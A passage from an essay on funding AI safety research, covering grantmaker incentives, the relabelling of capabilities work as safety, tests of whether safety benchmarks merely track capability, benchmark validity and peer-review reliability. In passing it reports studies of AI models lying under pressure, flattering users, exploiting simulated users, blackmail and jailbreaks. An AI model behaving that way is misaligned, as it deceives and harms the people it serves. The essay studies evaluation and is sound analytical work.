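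The count leaves out unpublished work, which may be substantial because companies keep some results from competitors and from people who would misuse them. The count is also old for this field. Since then, OpenAI has studied scheming with Apollo Research, and Anthropic's fellows have published work on blackmail by AI models, which reflects poorly on the company's products. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of companies' staff out of their analysis, and those values may explain some of this research.

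AI companies may hire grant recipients or buy their work, and increasingly they fund research too. Researchers who want to keep those options open will lean towards topics that companies find useful. They can honestly call many of these topics safety, because there is no clear line between safety and capabilities research. A foundation reading the resulting proposals will see researchers who seem to agree on what matters, but part of that agreement comes from the job market.

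### What funders want besides lower risk

Funders want to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they also have budgets to spend and results to show. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on its 2025 call for proposals within five months, or more if the applications were good enough. It had concluded that it spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024. Its technical team then increased its grants from $40 million to over $140 million in a year, and a grantmaker there reported that each dollar had about as much impact as before.

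The estimate may be right, but it comes from the people who chose the grants, and they can't count the catastrophes they prevented. A grantmaker under pressure to spend is also more likely to be criticized for rejecting a good project than for funding a hollow one. Rejected applicants will complain, and a rival funder may back them successfully, whereas a hollow project will probably produce some papers, and nobody may ever notice how little it achieved. The grantmaker has little reason to look for evidence that last year's grants achieved nothing.

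Funders also publish lists of the work they want, and applicants can learn from them which words to use. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, including experiments on whether models fake good behaviour during training. It warned that three others would face a high bar. One of these was entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI, although the foundation said that one of its two main reasons for funding research was the need for methods that work on superintelligent systems. An applicant with an unusual idea about superintelligence would have had an incentive to present it as work on one of the favourites.

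The foundation openly described the areas it chose as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and not as a list of the most important problems. This is practical because grantmakers can detect an empty proposal more easily in a subject they know. But it also means that researchers can learn more from the list about the evaluators than about where the risk lies.

On balance, publishing a list of research areas probably helps. Without one, people who know the grantmakers socially would still learn what they like to fund, while outsiders would have to guess. Open Philanthropy also published eligibility criteria and sample projects for each area, which make crude relabelling easier to spot.

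Open Philanthropy drew up the list with its technical advisers. In a small field, the people who understand a subject best often work for organisations that receive grants or hope to. By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through Open Philanthropy, and many organisations got around 80 per cent of their budgets from them. An adviser who works for such an organisation may hesitate to say that a topic the funder favours is overrated, particularly if her colleagues work on it. She may also sincerely think the topic is important, since that is probably why she chose it. Either way, the funder hears more support for its current priorities than a disinterested expert would give.

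### The dispute over written criteria

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group published a long criticism of how AI safety funders make decisions. He had an obvious grievance, since several of them had turned his group down and it had run out of money to pay its staff, but he also gave evidence. He looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found essentially nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism, the movement that supplies much of the field's money and staff. He also counted about four people with a research background for every one with political advocacy experience.

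He argued that grantmakers who used to be researchers find research easier to appreciate and are often friendly with researchers. Since they get almost no feedback on whether their grants reduce the risk, they can't correct this bias through experience. He thought this helped explain why the United States had, by his estimate, three AI governance researchers for every advocate.

His remedy is a written scoring sheet. In an earlier job he helped judge applications to run services for homeless people. A programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored anything that could not be counted, and applicants could see everyone's results. An evaluator could still favour friends, but only by writing down a false score, which he thought most people drawn to charitable work would refuse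 to do.

By contrast, Open Philanthropy's rejection letter to his group mentioned the group's "counterfactual impact" and doubts about its political skills, but gave no scores. The foundation had published six considerations for AI governance grants and said it weighed them holistically. Before the Long-Term Future Fund closed, one of its managers scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was at one time 2.9. But a single score for a whole project does not show why the manager liked it.

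The critic sent his draft to the five funders a week before publication. He received some factual corrections, and several grantmakers had already explained their approach to him:

- A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and said that his own deliberately employed people with different principles.
- Another grantmaker feared that recipients would chase the points. If a funder counted meetings with politicians, for example, advocates could arrange hundreds of useless ones with junior staff.
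- A third had once liked the idea of estimating how much each project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates so difficult that grantmakers mostly have to rely on their best judgement.

Open Philanthropy's letter also gave a reason unrelated to its staff's careers for preferring research. American tax law treats gifts to lobbying groups less favourably, so money for them is scarce. One of Open Philanthropy's senior grantmakers had written earlier that the foundation was very uncertain about which AI risks mattered most, so it had concentrated on training people and producing basic knowledge. He added that outsiders usually guessed wrong about why the foundation had rejected a project, and that it often rejected projects because another funder was a better fit.

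The critic would score the quality of meetings as well as their number, which is a good reply to the worry about useless ones. He would also let grantmakers overrule the total if they explained why in writing. His comparison with homeless shelters is weaker than it looks, because an inspector can see most of what matters about a shelter but cannot see a fall in the risk of catastrophe. A detailed public points system would therefore push safety researchers towards whatever earned points, as the bonus did with the builder, and would show dishonest applicants what to claim.

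Before deciding on a grant, funders could privately write down their reasons, including what they expect the project to achieve and what would count as failure. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, says it already attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. Such a record would let a funder notice later if a whole group of its favourite projects had missed their targets, though it would not stop an applicant from supplying false information.

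### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Some of the field's money comes from people and organisations that profit from AI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, most of it presumably shares in the company, and other employees have also made pledges. The co-founders' pledges are not legally binding, but even a small part of the money could change a field this small.

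Critics expect these donors to favour technical research that can go on alongside the companies' work, and to neglect campaigns to stop or slow the development of advanced AI. The donors could do this without cynicism. Someone who thought it wrong to build advanced AI would be unlikely to have founded an AI company, so the donors will tend to share a view of safety in which building it is acceptable. They also have a financial reason to worry less about capability spillovers, because a shareholder may gain from a faster way of training models, while a foundation that only wants to reduce the risk should count it as a drawback.

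OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project raises the question of whether a company can pay for independent research without affecting which projects are chosen. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the gift did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The gift makes up about a fifth of the fund, and the UK AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the backers.

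OpenAI says its money only paid for more of the projects that experts had already vetted. This is believable for the first round, because the institute was running the selection and had a large pool of reviewed proposals when OpenAI announced the gift. This arrangement is also much better than having OpenAI pick the recipients. But the assurance comes from the donor and covers only that round. The institute's staff and applicants might later avoid topics that would annoy a company that could give again, even if no one at OpenAI asks them to. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

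OpenAI encourages independent researchers to pursue exploratory and conceptual work, and says the leading companies are uniquely positioned to do research that needs access to the newest models and a lot of computing power. This division of labour is sensible given who has the computers, but if funders followed it closely, companies would do most of the research on the safety of their own latest products.

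### Two fields that measured relabelling

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often recipients of AI safety money misrepresent their work. The rate can't be estimated from known cases, because the most successful misrepresentations stay hidden. To find it, someone would have to take a random sample of grants, compare what the recipients told their funders with what they knew at the time, and get specialists to agree on which differences mattered. Researchers in two other fields have come closer to doing this.

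*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a tax break for firms that spend enough on research and development (R&D). From 2008, qualifying firms paid 15 per cent tax on their profits instead of the usual 25 per cent. To qualify, a firm had to report R&D spending of at least 6 per cent of sales if it was small, 4 per cent if medium-sized and 3 per cent if large.

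A large firm with sales of 300 million yuan, taxable profits of 20 million and R&D spending of 7.5 million, or 2.5 per cent of sales, would need to spend another 1.5 million on R&D to qualify for a tax saving of 2 million. Doing the extra research would gain it 0.5 million plus the value of the research, while relabelling 1.5 million of ordinary office costs as R&D would gain it nearly the full 2 million.

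Chen and colleagues used about 1.2 million yearly tax records from manufacturing firms. Many firms reported R&D just above the threshold for their own size, and they did not cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms already paid low taxes before 2008 and did not cluster. After the reform ended their special treatment, they also clustered, at 3 per cent. This is strong evidence that the tax break caused the pattern.

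Chinese firms report R&D as one kind of administrative expense, so they can easily move managers' salaries or travel costs into it. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for relabelling in firms' other administrative expenses. These fell abruptly at the thresholds, and in large firms the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues then fitted a model of firms' decisions to the data and estimated that relabelled expenses made up 24.2 per cent of reported R&D. Some firms may really have shifted money into research, or started to count research they had previously overlooked, so the researchers tested how far this would affect their estimates.

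Firms misreported in a way that was hard to check. They could not easily invent purchases, because the tax authorities held invoices from their trading partners, so they reclassified real costs where the line between categories was vague. A safety funder who checked only whether experiments took place could similarly miss real work mislabeled as safety research.

In the simulations, a larger tax cut or a lower threshold drew in less productive firms with more reason to relabel. Where relabelling is easy, a threshold could also get the government more real research for its money than a small tax credit for everyone, because inspectors could concentrate on the few firms that claimed the tax break.

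In the second case, the funders themselves applied the misleading label. Governments that give development aid mark the projects that are meant to limit climate change. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, searched the descriptions of 636,962 projects from 21 countries for signs of a real connection with climate, and added some coding by hand. Of the 10,414 projects the governments had marked, 4,321 were clearly related to climate change, 3,226 (31 per cent) clearly were not, and 2,867 had descriptions too thin to judge. The marked projects included a Belgian film festival, Swiss work on earthquake safety and a study of the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

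Those figures favour the governments because they count projects that help people adapt to climate change as qualifying. The official definition covered only projects that limit climate change, and just 27 per cent of the marked projects clearly met it.

Dishonesty cannot explain all of this, because officials also failed to mark 3,254 projects that did help to limit climate change, although marking them would have made their governments look better. But there were also signs of political influence. When the share of green politicians in a parliament rose by one percentage point, the share of aid projects with the climate marker rose by about 0.1 percentage points, regardless of the projects' content. Governments marked only 1.6 per cent of projects, so this change is noticeable, but it was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Michaelowa and Michaelowa also blame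 careless coding and confusion about the definition.

Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022) reports on a later project, in which researchers trained a language model on 1,500 climate projects and applied it to 2.7 million project descriptions to check climate aid. For 2016 to 2019, the model's estimate of climate aid was about 64 per cent below the official total. This gap doesn't measure lying either, because countries use different rules for what counts as climate aid, and a short description can leave out what makes a project relevant. For instance, a well may help people adapt to climate change in a region with worsening droughts but not elsewhere.

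The share of AI safety grants that are relabelled could be higher or lower than the quarter or third estimated for the Chinese tax break. It could be lower because the tax break depended on a precise threshold, and a firm that met the conditions could be fairly sure of the reward, whereas a grant applicant has to persuade a person who may ask awkward questions. It could be higher because tax inspectors had accounts and invoices to look at, while AI safety grantmakers have no agreed measure of how much a project reduces risk.

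The two studies make it more plausible that when a label brings money or approval, people will attach it to some work that does not deserve it, particularly where the label's boundary is vague, and that some of these people will be confused rather than dishonest. They also suggest that the same incentive can lead other people to do work that does deserve the label, so a funder who finds some relabelling shouldn't conclude that its whole programme has failed.

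### Why most recipients may be honest

There is a good case that misrepresentation is rarer in AI safety than these comparisons suggest. The tax cut is all a Chinese manufacturer gains from the government's effort to increase innovation. Many safety researchers, by contrast, share the funder's fear of catastrophe, and some turned down much higher pay at AI companies. If they win a grant for a useless project, they take money from work that might protect them and their families.

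Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if the agent and the principal have the same objective, the principal gets the best possible result by offering no bonus, because the agent already wants to divide their time well and knows better than the principal how to do it. A funder whose recipients share its objective should therefore give them unrestricted money and leave them alone.

Reputation also matters in a small field. One grantmaker estimates that only about 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants, and many of them know one another. Recipients come back for renewals, their former colleagues act as referees, and other researchers try to build on their results. A group that exaggerated badly to win one grant would risk all its later funding.

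Applicants don't always have to pretend to agree with the funder, either. The senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy wrote that the organization had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it about something fundamental, in some cases about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. Applicants who can get funding while admitting their doubts have less reason to hide them.

These are good reasons to think that outright fraud is uncommon among established safety researchers, but they give less reason to think exaggeration is uncommon. Someone who believes her project might save the world has an unselfish reason to present it favourably, because she thinks the money will do more good funding her work than anyone else's.

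The argument from pay also applies to only some recipients. A researcher who leaves an AI company for a nonprofit gives up money, but for a university laboratory with shrinking public funding, a safety grant may be the best offer available. Grantmakers also become less likely to know applicants' reputations as the field grows. The Alignment Project alone drew applicants from hundreds of institutions, and few grantmakers can know someone they trust at each one.

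## Testing whether a safety measure only tracks general capability

Many proposals promise to raise AI models' scores on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A grantmaker can check this kind of claim without knowing the applicant. If larger models score higher on the benchmark without any special effort, AI companies will probably raise the score anyway, and the grant would add little. Ren and colleagues designed a test for this in 2024, in the study that gave "safetywashing" its newer meaning.

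### From twelve benchmarks to one ranking

To measure general ability, Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more.

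They then looked for the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differed most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capability score is

Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂.

The weights are the numbers, with squares adding up to 1, that make C vary most across the models. A single score works well here because a model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others. C captured 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' scores, and 78 per cent in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. A reader of the researchers' summary post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, asked why they had not used a plain average, and one of the researchers replied that the results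 would probably have been very similar. A funder without a statistician could therefore use an average.

The last step is to rank the models twice, once by capability and once by their score on a safety benchmark, and compare the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation does this with the formula

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

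Suppose five models rank 1 to 5 on capability, with 5 the most capable. If their safety ranks, in the same order, are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, only the top two have swapped places. The squared differences add up to 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A funder should conclude that a more capable model will probably do well on this benchmark whether or not anyone pays for safety work, and should ask the applicant for other evidence of progress.

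If the safety ranks are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Making a model more capable does not seem to raise its safety score, so an applicant who raises the score has probably changed something other than capability. The funder still doesn't know whether that change makes the model safer.

Five models are also too few. They can be ranked in 120 orders, of which 41 give a correlation of −0.3 or lower, so a benchmark unrelated to capability would produce such a result about a third of the time. Only 5 of the 120 orders give 0.9 or more. The funder therefore learns something from a correlation of 0.9 but very little from one of −0.3.

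### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues applied the test to about two dozen safety measures for language models, reversing some scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance exams correlate at about 0.82.

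| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | It can answer graduate-level science questions (also used in research on supervising AI) | 0.78 |
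| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | It resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

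Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with the capability score. The researchers also estimated how much computing power developers had used to train 21 of the chat models. These estimates correlated with most of the safety scores about as closely as the capability score did, with a correlation of 0.83 for TruthfulQA, for example. This is useful support for the finding because the estimates do not depend on which 12 benchmarks the researchers chose to represent capability.

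Scores on some safety benchmarks have a strong negative correlation with general capability. Larger models know more about pathogens and flatter their users more, so a developer can't present a larger model as progress on the benchmarks that measure these problems. It makes sense for funders to look for projects on problems that get worse as models improve. But an applicant could raise such a score by making a model worse at everything, so the funder should also check whether the model's general ability fell.

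A benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether its scores track general capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both belong to "machine ethics", but ETHICS mostly tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two kinds of questions. Scores correlated with capability at −0.37 on questions where the passage does not contain the answer and an unbiased model should say so, and at 0.77 on questions where the passage does contain it. BBQ's creators included the second, easier kind as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on these questions as a measure of safety.

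The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a model that states confidence c and is right with probability a, the expected score is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a).

The first term measures calibration, but the second shrinks as a good model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 70 per cent of the time and has 70 per cent confidence in each answer. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Another is right 95 per cent of the time but has only 85 per cent confidence in each answer. It scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06, so it looks much better calibrated even though its calibration is worse. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy on a general knowledge test at 0.96. When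 Ren and colleagues used only the calibration term, the correlation fell to 0.20.

### Results on newer models

The models in the 2024 study are now far behind the best ones, so its findings may no longer hold. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It left out eight benchmarks whose scores were unreliable or barely separated the models, and compared the models' rankings on the rest.

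Their results broadly confirm the earlier ones. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held for both the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ behaves more like a measure of reasoning than other measures of bias do. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

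Some individual correlations look different on newer models. In the 2024 study, more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025. It found almost no correlation between resistance to jailbreaks and general knowledge in 21 models (0.08), and a modest positive one in an expanded set of 41 (0.34). It is hard to say how much really changed, because the two studies used different jailbreak tests and the 41-model correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.60. One possible explanation for a change is that developers of the best models have worked harder on preventing jailbreaks.

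Ren and colleagues expected such changes. In their post, they note that TruthfulQA tracked model size less closely when models were weaker, and they predict that sycophancy could change in the same way. A funder should therefore ask for the correlation on models like those the project will use, rather than treat the 2024 table as a list of approved and rejected benchmarks.

### Asking what a larger model would do

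A funder can apply the test by asking applicants which measure they expect to improve and whether it would also improve if someone simply trained a larger model. Applicants can often answer the second question from existing data. Desai and colleagues have published the answers and scores of all their models, so a team with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings fairly cheaply.

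The correlation describes the benchmark, but the funder also wants to know about the applicant's method. The applicant can test the method by comparing the original model, the same model with the method applied, and a larger model without it. Here are invented results for two proposals, scored out of 100.

| | Safety score | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| **More truthful answers** | | |
| Original model | 60 | 50 |
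| Original model with the method | 68 | 56 |
| Larger model without the method | 70 | 58 |
| **Resistance to jailbreaks** | | |
| Original model | 40 | 50 |
| Original model with the method | 65 | 50 |
| Larger model without the method | 38 | 58 |

In the first proposal, the method improved truthfulness and general ability in about the same proportion as using a larger model did. It is probably a way of making models more capable, which a company would have strong reason to pay for. In the second, the method made the model much harder to jailbreak without changing its general ability, while a larger model was slightly easier to jailbreak. The second applicant has therefore improved something that making models larger would not have improved, though the funder still has to decide whether jailbreaks matter enough for existential risk.

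A method can also raise a score that tracks general capability while leaving that capability unchanged. The method would still have had a real effect, so a high correlation shouldn't rule a proposal out. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can isolate a method's effect by holding the model constant, but they doubt that a field will keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, early research on whether image models could cope with corrupted pictures proposed measures that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them. A funder can maintain the norm more easily than a whole field can, because it can ask every applicant for results with the model held constant.

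The funder should also ask whether the team has already made this comparison. A team would be misrepresenting the project if it found that a larger model did just as well and left that out of the proposal.

### Objections to the test

One reader of the researchers' post pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers may also have given them more safety training. If so, past safety work could explain why safety scores rise with capability, and the scores might stop rising if a funder saw a high correlation and stopped paying for that work. The base models are partial evidence against this explanation. Developers have done much less to shape their behaviour, but their scores still correlated with capability, at 0.70 on TruthfulQA and 0.64 on MT-Bench. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show cause and effect, but called them a practical starting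 point for working out which safety problems will persist. The researcher thought the method made most sense for models built with the same mix of techniques.

Another objection is that a measure can track capability and still concern a real danger. A model that misunderstands what people consider harmful could do a lot of damage, even if larger models understand it better. Ren and colleagues' advice to leave such problems to scaling is sound if the improvement comes early enough and is large enough, but a rank correlation can't show either. If scores rose with every increase in capability, but only from 60.0 to 60.5, the correlation would be 1 and the problem would be almost as bad as before. A method that added ten points to such a score would be a major advance. A funder should check how much scores improve in larger models, not only whether they improve.

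The test would also give the wrong result for benchmarks meant to warn people. A good benchmark of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon should track capability, because more capable models are more dangerous in this way. In their post, the researchers call such benchmarks "diagnostic" and limit their argument to benchmarks on which developers try to raise their scores. A funder would make a serious mistake by rejecting a better warning benchmark because its results rose with model size.

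Much safety research has no benchmark score to test. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (harmful behaviour that someone has hidden in a model) because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Theoretical work on alignment and research on AI governance may never produce a model score. If a funder gave extra credit for passing the test, researchers would have a reason to leave these subjects for ones that are easier to score. The test is best kept for proposals that already rely on a benchmark.

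Applicants who know about the test can also choose measures that pass it. Wang and colleagues show how much this choice can matter on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of what AI agents did and label each record safe or unsafe. Under the benchmark's usual scoring rule, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their general knowledge. When the models were scored by the share of safe records they labelled correctly, the correlation was 0.16, and an applicant could report that result alone without saying anything false.

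The choice of models gives applicants even more freedom. That 0.16 correlation came from 20 models, but it was 0.85 across the first nine that Wang and colleagues tested. They also thought at first that models that did well on R-Judge did badly on a test of harmful behaviour, because the correlation was −0.64 across seven models, but it was 0.02 across 18. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A funder should choose the models and the scoring rule itself, and put little weight on a correlation from fewer than about 20 models.

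### Whether the benchmark measures safety at all

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, because scoring models by coin toss would also give a correlation close to zero. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, looked at whether real benchmarks with low or negative correlations can predict harmful behaviour. They trained 11 of the chat models from the 2024 study to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do something harmful or agreement with their political views. They then measured how far each model learned to exploit those users and compared this with its earlier scores on seven safety benchmarks.

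Most of the benchmarks predicted little about how much harm the models did. Sycophancy scores predicted harm well when users asked a general chatbot for advice (−0.87, meaning that models with safer scores did less harm), but not when the chatbot was acting as a therapist. Models that scored as safer on Discrim-Eval did less harm as therapists but more harm in political conversations. The evidence is limited to eleven fairly small models and three artificial settings, but it is a good reason not to assume that a benchmark is useful because it has a low correlation with capability.

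A funder therefore needs a second test, to check whether a good score supports the applicant's claim about it. Psychologists call this construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. A funder can adapt their checklist for new benchmarks to grant proposals. Suppose an applicant promises to make models less deceptive and to show this on a deception benchmark.

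The funder should first ask what the applicant means by deception. Bean and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of these definitions were contested. If the applicant counts any false answer as deception, a model could score as less deceptive just by learning more facts.

The next check is whether something else could change the score. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate honesty from knowledge. It gives a model a reason to lie about a fact, for example by asking it to write a press statement, then asks about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believes. A statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more facts (correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).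 The benchmark is a much better measure of honesty than TruthfulQA, but it does not count a model as lying if the model avoids the question or has no consistent belief. Some weaker models may therefore look honest because they know too little to lie.

Agent benchmarks can reward failure in a similar way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 24 of 40 benchmarks for AI agents measure safety alone, and only four combine it with usefulness in one score or test whether the agent refuses too much. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks, and an agent that tries to do harm and fails also gets a safe score. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable of 18 models, had the best AgentHarm score. On R-Judge, labelling every record "unsafe" without reading it would score 0.69 under the usual rule, higher than five of the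 21 models Wang and colleagues tested.

The applicant should also explain where the questions came from and whether the improvement could be due to chance. More than a quarter of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on material chosen because it was available, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. If a deception score rises from 62 to 65 on 100 questions, the difference may be due to chance.

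A funder concerned with catastrophe will find it hardest to establish how a benchmark score relates to the danger. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 per cent tested only for known, predefined kinds of failure. They also found that 79 per cent relied mainly on pass rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A model that gives a rude answer once in 100 attempts could get the same score as one that helps with a pathogen once in 100 attempts. Yu and colleagues also suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. This would make the score reflect everyday harm better, but it could give almost no weight to a rare request that might lead to a catastrophe.

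Only about half of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. One useful kind of evidence is agreement with a different test of the same thing. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks in a separate test (a correlation of 0.72). This is good evidence that both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests. An applicant seeking funding to prevent models from acting against their developers without being asked would need a different benchmark, because this correlation is not evidence about whether a model would do that.

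## Reviews, audits and replication

A benchmark comparison can show whether a method does more than a larger model would, but a funder has to question people or look at records to learn whether the applicant left out failed experiments or had already planned to do the same work. The table lists the main ways to do this, roughly in the order a funder meets them.

| Check | Can catch | Usually misses |
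|---|---|---|
| Expert review of the application | Implausible claims, crude relabelling, spillovers that specialists would expect | Whatever the applicant left out |
| References | Relabelling and bad early results that colleagues know about | What only the applicant knows |
| Progress reports | Unannounced changes of plan, broken promises | False reports that fit together |
| Inspection of code, data and spending | Invented or overstated results, money spent on other work | Relabelling, experiments that left no record |
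| Independent replication | Results that don't hold up | Relabelling |
| Tips from insiders | Relabelling, concealed spillovers, misused money | Misrepresentation by someone who works alone |

### Expert review of the application

Reviewers judge a project mostly from what the applicant has written. A good reviewer will notice when the planned work can't answer the research question, or when a proposal on faster training mentions catastrophe only in its opening paragraph. She may also know that a technique tends to make models more capable, even if the applicant doesn't mention it. But she can't see a failed experiment that the applicant left out, and she can rarely tell whether the group would have done the work without the funding.

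The ARM Fund, which pays for work on reducing AI risk, says in *Our grantmaking process* that it tries to screen out projects that could speed up AI progress or contribute to safetywashing, and to avoid people who might commit academic fraud. As at the Long-Term Future Fund, a lead assessor scores each application first, and other managers read that assessment before adding their own scores. If a misleading claim convinces the lead assessor, the other managers therefore start from an assessment based on it. Further reviewers then check approved grants, but mainly on subjects such as charity law, and almost every grant passes.

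Experts also disagree widely about the same proposal. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They collected scores and written critiques from 43 reviewers for the same 25 applications, and found no agreement in either. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a university news article, adds that each reviewer consistently turned weaknesses into scores, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

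Discussion doesn't solve the problem of disagreement between reviewers. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before panels met. Afterward, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels that had discussed the same applications, because panel members had persuaded one another and different panels had settled on different views.

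Pier and colleagues' result probably makes reviewers look worse than they are. The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers had to separate good proposals from very good ones. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee measured reliability across all 72 applications to another biomedical programme, including the weak ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from reviewers or chance. For a single reviewer it was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. Reliability fell, sometimes to zero, when they kept only the best applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a score would clear a hypothetical funding threshold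 for 81 to 82 per cent of poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 per cent of the top ones. Reviewers can therefore be fairly good at rejecting bad proposals, but this is little help against a careful applicant who misrepresents a project, because that applicant will write a good proposal.

A funder can improve reliability by averaging more reviews. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

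kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that the reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. If it is 0.2, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.43 and the average of twelve has 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. To reach that standard, the Alignment Project would have needed twelve reviews for each of its 800 applications, or 9,600 in total.

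Reviewers may agree even less about safety relevance, the question that matters most to a safety funder. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals. Three reviewers gave a reliability of about 0.2 for a project's overall impact. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers for overall impact and 17 to 21 for significance, the criterion closest to safety relevance. All of these proposals also eventually won funding, so the estimates may again be too pessimistic. Choosing specialists may not help. Hesselberg and colleagues expected them to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists' scores differed by about 15 per cent more, perhaps because specialists notice more debatable points.

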